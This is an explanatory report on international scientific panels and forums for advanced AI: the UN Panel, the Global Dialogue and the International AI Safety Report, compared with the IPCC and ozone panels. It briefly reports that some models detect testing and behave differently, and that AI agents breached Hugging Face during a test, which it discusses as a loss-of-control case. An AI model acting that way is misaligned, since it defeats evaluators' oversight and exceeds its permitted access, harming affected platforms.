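# International bodies for assessing and discussing advanced AI: scientific panels, forums and their limits

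## What would an international body for advanced AI do?

An international body for advanced AI is an organisation or a regular meeting through which governments study or discuss the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Governments have tried two main designs. A scientific panel is a group of experts with a mandate to assess what is known and report it to governments. The best-known example from another field is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A forum is a recurring meeting where governments, and often companies and others, discuss AI without binding themselves to the result.

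In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), and a forum, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Outside the UN, governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023. The first summit led to the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), in which independent scientists survey the research. None of these bodies can order a company to change or withdraw a model.

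### Foundation models and their makers

Most of the discussion concerns foundation models, which many writers call general-purpose models. These are large, broadly trained AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The second Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 among its examples. A developer trains such a model on very large collections of text, images or code and then refines it for use. The same model can summarise documents, write software or carry out actions on a computer. Companies in healthcare, finance and education may build products on it, so one fault can spread to all of them.

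A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. The set of these models changes constantly, which complicates the work of any body with a mandate to monitor them.

Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model, so development is concentrated in the United States and China. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. According to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of notable models. The report also puts the United States' share of the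 computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75%, China's at 15% and all other countries' at 10%. The model counts may well understate how concentrated the frontier is, because under the definition of the research organisation Epoch AI, a model can qualify as notable through citations or historical significance, not only through top performance.

Most governments therefore depend on what a few foreign companies tell them. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Leading companies also have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. Some laws now require disclosure, but the UN Panel found that government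 experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves.

### Two questions, two designs

A scientific panel assesses what is known about advanced AI, while a forum discusses what to do about it and with whom. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, makes the same division and is largely the origin of the two UN bodies. It proposed a scientific panel to create "common understanding" and a policy dialogue to find "common ground", and compared their relationship to that between the IPCC and the UN climate conference.

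The UN General Assembly established both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It gave the Panel the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly set up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and to share good practice. Guests at the first Dialogue included governments, technology companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

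Separating scientific assessment from political discussion has practical benefits. If scientists recommend a policy, governments that dislike it have a motive to attack the science. Diplomats who must first settle the facts among themselves may never get to the policy. But a panel that never hears from governments can spend a year on questions no policymaker is asking. Under the UN arrangement, the Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij describes the Dialogue as a political track to which the Panel adds a "scientific backbone", and argues that they are most valuable when governments use them together.

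### Synthesis and evaluation

"Technical assessment" can mean either synthesis or evaluation, which differ greatly in cost. Synthesis means reading, weighing and summarising research by others. Evaluation means testing a model directly for what it can do or how it behaves.

Synthesis takes little more than expert time and a careful review process. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They worked from evidence published before December 2025.

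To evaluate a model, a body needs access to it, computing power and engineers who can design tests. Anyone with an account can put questions to a commercial model, but some methods for detecting whether a model is being honest require a view of its internal activity, which only the developer can grant for a closed model. Tests also become less useful over time, because models now score almost perfectly on many standard ones and answers to public tests can leak into training data. Evaluators are therefore moving from fixed question sets to simulated working environments, which the UN Panel notes are more expensive to build. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. No UN body does this kind of work, which falls mainly to developers and to AI institutes (national government bodies that evaluate advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute).

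A synthesis can be no better than the evaluations and other studies its writers can read, so any gaps left by developers' secrecy also limit a panel's work. AI safety institutes can do synthesis as well as evaluation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) identifies scientific consensus-building as a promising form of cooperation among them and notes that the UK institute led the first Safety Report effort.

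### A typology of institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written before any of the current institutions existed, describes possible institutions and eight functions they could perform. Its eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Four of the functions concern research and access: doing safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computer chips.

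They then fitted the functions to four model institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, on the pattern of the IPCC.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for immunisation.
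- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers, computing power and models in one place, like the physics laboratory CERN.

The typology sorts institutions by what they produce. None of its four types is primarily a forum, and it includes talks between governments only as a means of producing something else.

The Commission is the closest precursor of today's panels, but Ho and colleagues were cautious about it. In their scheme, consensus-building helps to spread benefits and make development safer, but does nothing directly to harmonise regulation or manage rivalry between states. They also expected a Commission to be difficult to run because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment drew on 234 scientists from 66 states and some 14,000 papers. A Commission might have to stimulate research itself by holding conferences and publishing research agendas.

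Another worry was that the body could become politicised if states nominated its experts, as they do for the IPCC, because AI has no mature discipline comparable to climate science to shield them from political interests. Broad geographic representation would make the body more legitimate but might make agreement harder. The paper concluded that the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a Commission, especially a politically representative one, might fail to build consensus. The pace of change might call for lighter and less official advisory panels.

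Governments have since tried both versions. The Safety Report resembles the lighter one, and the UN Panel resembles the representative one. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The shortage of research has eased somewhat, as the 2026 Safety Report cites more than a thousand works. Pace remains a problem, though the UN Panel's yearly reports partly address it. By comparison, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, as Tony Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

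### Functions and suitable designs

Other lists of functions overlap heavily with this one. The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) named seven functions in its interim report, including regularly assessing the state of AI, harmonising standards, coordinating emergency response and developing binding norms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, covers scientific consensus, standards, auditing, and ways to verify and reward compliance. The table condenses these lists into seven functions and matches each with a design.

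| Function | What it involves | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific agreement | Experts set out what researchers agree on, where they differ and what nobody yet knows | Panel |
| Early warning | Experts alert governments to a new capability or incident without waiting for the next full report | Panel that can issue short briefs, with AI institutes supplying test results |
| Sharing information | Governments and companies exchange incident reports and experience with rules | Forum; a smaller group for confidential material |
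| Forming norms | States and developers work out what counts as responsible conduct | Forum |
| Coordinating rules | Governments make their national rules compatible | Forum to set the direction, standards bodies to write the detail |
| Building capacity | Countries acquire skills, staff and computing power | Fund or training network; a panel can identify needs and a forum can seek money |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors verify that states or companies keep to agreed rules | Neither; an agency with legal rights of access |

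Panels are less suited to early warning than the table suggests. The UN Panel may publish thematic briefs between annual reports, and it issued the first in September 2026, on AI agents (software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf). According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the brief followed a breach of the online platform Hugging Face by agents between May and July, during a test that OpenAI had initiated. Two months is fast for an international body, but the warning still came after the incident.

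Neither a scientific panel nor a forum can check compliance, because a panel has no inspectors and a forum has no agreed rules to check against. Proposals for this function tend to borrow from nuclear arms control, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents, and above all from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence considered recommending an AI agency but decided against it for the time being. It left monitoring, verification and enforcement to be taken up later if the risks become more acute.

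### The evidence dilemma

All bodies in this field face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They can act now on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. The best systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect, and major legislation usually takes years.

Acting early can go wrong. For instance, some current rules apply to models above a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve results by letting a model calculate for longer when it answers, which the threshold does not capture.

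Waiting can also go wrong. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. After the Hugging Face breach, Bengio said that "all three" conditions for such a loss (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system that summer. Within seven months, the evidence on loss of control, which had come largely from laboratory studies and forecasts, also included a real incident. Bengio's later statement does not mean that people had lost control for good.

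A panel can get findings to ministers sooner and tell them how certain those findings are. It can only summarise existing studies, so evaluations are needed to produce new evidence. Forums can use if-then commitments, in which the parties agree in advance what they will do if a specified danger sign appears. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, typically with commitments of this kind. Governments could negotiate similar commitments before the evidence is complete, provided that someone they trust can tell them when the sign has appeared.

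### Timeline

- 2018: Canada and France propose an international panel on AI.
- July 2023: Ho and colleagues publish their typology of institutions.
- October 2023: The UN Secretary-General appoints an advisory body on AI.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom for the first AI summit and initiate the Safety Report.
- May 2024: The second summit takes place in Seoul.
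- September 2024: UN member states agree, in the Global Digital Compact, to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.
- January 2025: The first full Safety Report appears.
- February 2025: The third summit takes place in Paris.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 without a vote, establishing the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- February 2026: The second Safety Report appears, ahead of a summit in India.
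- March 2026: The UN Panel holds its first meeting.
- 1 July 2026: The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI releases its preliminary report.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue takes place in Geneva.

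## How do the climate and biodiversity panels work, and does the model fit AI?

The IPCC, on which Ho and colleagues modelled their proposed Commission, has existed since 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and scientists write its reports. It has completed six assessments, in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2023, according to *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*.

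### An IPCC assessment, step by step

Under the IPCC's procedural rules (2013), work begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Government representatives, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether to go ahead and, if so, agree on the outline, schedule and budget. Politics already plays a part at this stage. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* reports that governments have sometimes opposed even the term "fossil fuel" in an outline, in some cases because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

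Three working groups write the main reports, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on ways of limiting climate change. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the elected scientists who lead each working group choose them and may add people who were not nominated. They have to aim for a range of scientific views, a gender balance, a mix of new and experienced authors, and normally at least two authors from developing countries. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors take every substantial comment seriously.

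The authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions if they check the quality themselves. They may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts as sources, and generally may not use newspapers. They grade their findings by the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among researchers, and must describe dissenting views that have significant scientific support.

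The drafts then go through three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft for at least six weeks, and normally eight. Governments and experts comment on the second draft for at least eight weeks, and governments then have at least eight more to comment on the summary for policymakers. The comment periods alone therefore take at least 22 weeks, unless the Panel decides to shorten them. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The sixth assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (Kenny and Geese, 2025).

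At the end, governments endorse the results, scrutinizing some texts more closely than others. They "accept" a working group's full report without discussing each line. They "approve" its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, with the authors in the room. After the working groups have finished, a smaller team writes a synthesis report, and governments "adopt" its longer text section by section.

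An approval session usually lasts a week. If a few delegations object to a sentence, the chair may send them to the back of the room for an informal "huddle" with the authors. If many object, a contact group meets separately, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If objections remain, delegates can record them in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the passage. The authors' main protection is that the summary must match the underlying chapters. De Pryck explains that delegates generally cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

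### The biodiversity platform and the ozone panels

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, shares the IPCC's most distinctive feature, which is that member governments approve the summaries for policymakers. It differs mainly in also drawing on indigenous and local knowledge. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) advises leaving assessments to scientists and letting other groups lobby later. It treats IPBES as a partial exception, but considers it too early to judge the results. According to the paper, biodiversity got a permanent panel much later than climate because no powerful state championed one and the United States saw no need for it, although scientists broadly agreed on how severe the losses were.

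The ozone panels follow a different design. They serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. The three panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) counts nine full assessments since 1991, with a tenth due at the end of 2026. After each assessment, the parties decide what the next one should address. The panels also send the parties yearly progress reports.

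Governments have much less say over the ozone panels' reports than over the IPCC's. The science panel's lead authors, review editors and invited reviewers meet to discuss the summary for policymakers and agree on its key messages themselves. An earlier version of the technology panel's rules, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, bars members from taking instructions from governments or industry. The panel must forward its committees' reports to the parties unchanged, except for agreed editorial and factual corrections. It may comment on the reports but not recommend policy.

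The technology panel also answers specific questions through five committees for different industrial sectors. The parties ask them, for example, whether a country's request for an exemption is justified or how much money the treaty's fund will need. At talks in July 2025, delegates relied on these experts to make progress on draft decisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

The panels cost little to run. In 2025 their meetings cost about $22,000 and travel for experts from developing countries cost about $316,000, which together made up about 6% of the treaty trust fund's costs. The experts volunteer their time, and hosts often lend rooms. Some hosts have a commercial interest. In 2025 the refrigeration committee met at the manufacturer Danfoss in Denmark and as a guest of Midea in China. To manage such ties, the panel's rules require members to declare relevant business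 interests and company funding every year.

| | IPCC | Ozone panels |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | About every six to seven years | At least every four years |
| Between assessments | Special reports and technical papers | Yearly progress reports and answers to the parties' questions |
| Size | 782 authors in the sixth assessment | 66 people at the science panel's review meeting; 32 members on effects; 19 on technology, plus committees of 14 to 38 |
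| Final say on the summary | Governments, line by line | For the science panel, scientists and reviewers |
| Main users | Governments negotiating climate policy | Treaty parties reviewing existing controls |

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The most influential account of why some assessments matter and others do not comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues at Harvard. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), they studied how research reaches decision makers in fields such as water management, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Their 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. They concluded that information influences decisions only if its users see it as credible, relevant ("salient" in the paper) and legitimate.

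Information is credible if users believe it is scientifically sound. Most users cannot check this, so they judge by who took part and how. Information is relevant if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was fair and took account of the user's values and circumstances.

A serious weakness in any one of these can make an assessment fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a predecessor of IPBES, had scientific standing, but the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy because so few of their scientists were involved.

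Efforts to make an assessment more relevant, credible or fair often damage one of the other qualities. If governments help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has biased the science. Keeping scientists apart from politicians has the opposite effects. Wider participation makes the process fairer but can shift the subject away from what a particular audience wanted to know. The IPCC's approval procedure is one way of settling these conflicts. It gives governments a real stake in the result, while the authors' role in the approval session is supposed to protect the science.

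This framework is better at explaining failures than predicting them, because different audiences judge the same report differently and Cash and colleagues do not say how much credibility or legitimacy is enough. It does show that an AI panel would face a difficult choice over whether to include employees of the leading developers. They know the most about frontier models, so excluding them would deprive the panel of expertise, but including them could make its findings look like the industry's own.

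### Do assessments change policy?

The IPCC's work underpinned the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, according to *What is the IPCC’s assessment style and what shaped it?*. Sentences and figures from its summaries also appear in ministers' speeches and in negotiations, as *Politics of approval* describes. It is much harder to show that the IPCC has affected climate change itself.

Andresen and colleagues compared six environmental regimes, meaning the rules and institutions that states have built around a shared problem. They call the ozone regime a rare success, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after the climate regime began in 1992, and the loss of biodiversity grew worse. They attribute most of the difference to politics. Where conflicts of interest are strong, a regime tends to be weak even if the scientists agree. The design of the scientific body can help but is "seldom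 decisive". In their starkest case, scientists warned in 1900 that whalers were taking too many large whales, but the whaling nations continued to do so.

The order of events in the ozone case supports this reading. American scientists raised the alarm in 1974, and negotiations began in 1981. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 helped bring about the Montreal Protocol two years later. The standing panels date only from 1989, so they may have helped the treaty develop but could not have helped create it. With climate change, the panel came first, and when the IPCC published its first report in 1990, governments had no agreed controls to adjust. A comparison of six regimes cannot separate a panel's effect from other influences, but it gives little reason to expect that copying the ozone panels would reproduce the ozone result.

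Some prominent findings do not reach legislators. In late 2023 Kenny and Geese had a polling company ask 100 British members of parliament when global emissions had to peak to limit warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC's answer, 2025, had made headlines the year before. Just under 15% chose it, about the same share as among the public, and around a third chose 2040 or later. The survey covered only one finding and left out ministers, who have officials to brief them. Still, the United Kingdom has been a leader in climate policy, and its government's line-by-line approval had evidently not made the finding familiar to its legislators.

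### Does government approval weaken the findings?

The best evidence on how these summaries change comes from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). The paper compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew longer, by 17% to 53%. The paper also classified all 886 changes to the fifth assessment's summary on impacts and adaptation. IPCC authors made 598 of these before the approval session began, mainly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or easier to follow. The 288 changes made during the session more often concerned policy relevance, additional examples and emphasis.

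So governments mostly asked for more explanation. But Chris Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary they examined most closely, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The word counts are easy to check, while the classification of motives depends more on the judgement of people who were involved.

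The same study also found large cuts where the text touched on the obligations of particular countries. In the fifth assessment's summary on limiting climate change, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures that showed emissions by region or income group. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and De Pryck reports that several did not want such material in the summary. Some authors complained that it had become a summary by policymakers instead of a summary for policymakers.

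Disputed passages sometimes survive. At the session in 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget", which limits how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit. The passage on cumulative emissions was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved, according to *Changing climate change*, yet it grew from 145 words to 275. In another case, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

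Authors see governments' written comments in advance and may drop a point they expect to lose, which counting words in later drafts will not reveal. The count by Mach and colleagues also ends with the fifth assessment. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* summarises press reports that delegates from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat later won changes to the latest synthesis summary that contradict the scientific evidence.

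Approval adds little delay. The last round of government comments and the approval session take a little over two months of a six-to-seven-year cycle. Most of the time goes into planning, writing and large-scale earlier reviews. Approval also commits a government to little. After approving the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference, it then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

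### How well does the model fit AI?

Much of the evidence on frontier models appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts, and some of it is never made public. The IPCC's rules already permit industry reports and unpublished manuscripts, as long as reviewers can see a copy, so an AI panel under the same rules could cite a developer's report on its own safety tests. It could not rely on results that the developer had shown only to the panel's authors in confidence, and it would have to relax the IPCC's ban on blogs, because developers publish serious findings there. The duty to check the quality of sources would be harder to meet, because outsiders often lack the access they would need to repeat a company's test.

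Methods are also less settled in AI than in climate science. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that there is no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how a system might fail and estimate the probability of each failure. Nobody can list every possible failure of general-purpose AI, because it operates in open-ended settings. A panel can still grade its confidence in findings, as the IPCC does, but it should expect to give low grades to many of the findings that governments care about most.

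The politics of AI look more like those of climate than those of ozone. Experts disagree about the size of the risks, and the companies with the most to lose from strict limits also hold much of the evidence. By the reasoning of Andresen and colleagues, both conditions reduce the likely influence of scientific advice. No global treaty sets limits on AI models, so an AI panel has no equivalent of the parties to the ozone treaty, who ask specific questions every year about existing controls. Governments could partly make up for this without a treaty by asking a panel narrow questions, such as which tests for a given danger are reliable enough to use in regulation.

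### How fast would a report age?

A climate report becomes incomplete over time, but the physics it describes stays the same, whereas many statements about AI concern products that developers replace within months. To see how quickly an AI report could become outdated, suppose that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every *d* months. After *T* months, it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*. The table assumes a doubling time of between four and seven months and measures *T* from the report's cutoff date for new evidence.

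| Time since the cut-off | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 22 weeks (the IPCC's minimum comment periods) | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| 6 years | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times |

If models could handle one-hour tasks at the cut-off, they could handle tasks of three to eight hours a year later. After six years at the faster rate, they could handle tasks of 262,000 hours, or around 130 years of full-time work for one person. This calculation illustrates how reports go out of date and is not a forecast, because a trend this steep could slow down or stop being meaningful long before then. The doubling time could also be shorter than assumed, and a doubling time of three months would mean 16-fold growth in a year.

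Results under the fast and slow assumptions differ by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and 210 after six, so with a long cycle readers cannot tell how far out of date a report is. Not all of its contents would age at this rate. Statements about what models can do go out of date first, while findings about, for example, the weaknesses of a testing method or the effects of company secrecy may hold for years.

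The IPCC has no quick way to update a published report with new findings. Its procedure for correcting published reports covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It explicitly rules out changes to reflect new knowledge, which have to wait for another report.

### What faster reports give up

Annual reports are the most obvious remedy, and the UN chose them for its own panel. But the IPCC's comment periods alone would take up more than 40% of the year, not counting time for writing and revision. An annual panel has to shorten the rounds, combine them or invite fewer reviewers. It also has little time for governments to approve the text line by line, though some proposals would give governments a vote on AI assessments. It therefore loses some chances to catch errors, as well as the sense of shared ownership that approval is meant to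 create.

Interim updates, which the Safety Report also uses, follow an even lighter process. The ozone science panel holds no formal meeting for its yearly progress reports. Its co-chairs consult one another and other key scientists as necessary. This works partly because a full assessment with a proper review meeting follows every four years and can correct any mistakes in the updates. Even this light process takes time and money. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat set out options for making the treaty's work more efficient, one of which would reduce the progress reports to one every four years.

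Short briefs on a single subject, such as the UN Panel's thematic briefs, can be faster still. The IPCC's equivalent is the technical paper, which goes through two review rounds of at least four weeks each and needs no formal approval by governments. This lighter review is acceptable because technical papers may use only material from existing IPCC reports, which has already been through full review. A brief on a new AI capability cannot rely on earlier review in this way, as the evidence may be only weeks old and no earlier report will have assessed it. The IPCC's labelling rule is worth copying for such briefs. Every technical paper must carry a notice at the front that it has undergone expert and government review but that the Panel has not considered it for acceptance or approval.

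Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which states themselves gather and analyse data on risks and the UN collates their reports, as the World Health Organization does for epidemics. This would spare the UN much of the cost and could provide information between assessments. But it would sacrifice independent scrutiny, because states would be reporting on themselves.

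Another possibility is to produce fast reports and politically agreed reports separately. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), which grew out of an expert meeting, suggests that the UN produce periodic reports with deep involvement from member states, while a separate international body continues annual assessments of advanced AI. Governments would find it harder to disown the UN reports, and the scientists writing the annual ones could publish a finding without waiting for every government to accept it.

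## How is the International AI Safety Report made, and what has it changed?

The Safety Report is the separate annual assessment of advanced AI that the Carnegie paper wanted to continue. Scientists write it, governments do not have to approve it, and it covers only general-purpose AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC as an inspiration, but the two bodies finalize their texts in very different ways.

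### From the interim version to the 2026 edition

The original plan was to publish twice in 2024. The interim version came out in May, six months after the Bletchley summit and in time for the one in Seoul. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues) puts the number of contributing experts at 75. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, about a month late, with around 100 contributors. It covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them. The 2026 edition keeps the same structure.

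The organisers introduced "Key Updates", short reports on particular developments, because the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. One of its findings was that three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. In this case, the update reached policymakers ten weeks before the 2026 edition made much the same point.

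The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in India. Planning had begun a year earlier. About two months passed between the cut-off for evidence and publication, less than half the time that the IPCC allows for comments alone.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities ("emerging risks") and leaves most broader social questions to other assessments, including the UN Panel's. It adds forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

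### Who decides what goes in

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The 2026 edition describes a very similar division of labour.

| Role | Who did it for the 2026 edition | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Decides on scope, writers and final wording |
| Writing team | More than 30 people, mostly from universities and research organisations | Drafts the text and responds to comments |
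| Senior advisers | 24 researchers and policy experts | Comment on the draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comments on the draft but has no veto |
| Secretariat | Nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | Recruits writers, collects comments and coordinates edits |
| Outside reviewers | 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations | Comment on the draft |

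The report's chair has far more power than anyone in the IPCC, where a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence for hours. Under the 2024 rules, the advisory panel meets at least twice for each report, and the chair and secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version and can have their disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

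Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, used this right in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace quotes his dissent, which "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". Yet in an interview before publication, the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he had called the report crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate. The procedure let readers see this objection from a supportive government's nominee without obliging Bengio to rewrite the text.

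Panel members represent their governments in different ways. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed professors from Brazil, China and India alongside serving officials such as France's national coordinator for AI. Seoighe described himself as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). Members are also responsible for promoting the findings at home, which gives the Report an advocate in each country but does not commit any ministry to act on it.

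No member of the 2026 report's writing team lists a leading AI developer as an employer, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. This compromise by Bengio and colleagues let the developers point out errors without deciding what the text said.

Neither industry nor government controlled the content of the 2025 edition, but both had ways to influence it. Government nominees and companies comment on drafts, and staff at a government institute coordinate the edits. The UK government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore too strong. The IPCC publishes its drafts, the comments on them and the writers' replies, but the AI report's 2024 rules do not require this, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of these reviewers changed.

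Accounts differ on who set the rules. In August 2024 the Carnegie paper criticized the United Kingdom for setting them unilaterally. The UK government later described them as agreed between the chair and the advisory panel. Both accounts may be right, since the panel could have accepted rules that British officials had drafted.

The United Kingdom also carries much of the cost. It commissioned the Report, supplies most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. The 2024 rules contain no budget and no formula for sharing expenses. In 2025 the UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they found a long-term international host. It was still providing it a year later, with help from Mila. This arrangement avoids a lot of negotiation, but the Report could lose most of its staff if the UK government changed its priorities.

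### Sources without peer review

The 2024 rules let the writers cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, on the grounds that the field moves quickly. The rules do not define "high quality", so the writers, and ultimately the chair, must judge it. Other rules limit the damage a bad judgement could do. Reports must acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite, disclose contributors' interests, and show where experts agree and where they disagree. They must not recommend policies.

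Because the Report can use preprints and company reports, it can also repeat a company's account of its own product before anyone else has checked it. Reviewers from rival companies and universities offer some protection, but they too see only what the company has published.

### What the 2026 edition concludes

Bengio and colleagues make their firmest claims about capabilities. They found that general-purpose AI had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and working autonomously. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Progress was uneven, and the same systems could miscount the objects in a picture.

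A press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026) gave a more striking figure, tasks of "multiple hours", but omitted the word "reliably". Both statements can be true, because an agent may sometimes finish a long task that it usually fails. A minister who read only the press release would have formed a different idea of what companies could safely delegate to these systems. All the figures describe models now at least a year old.

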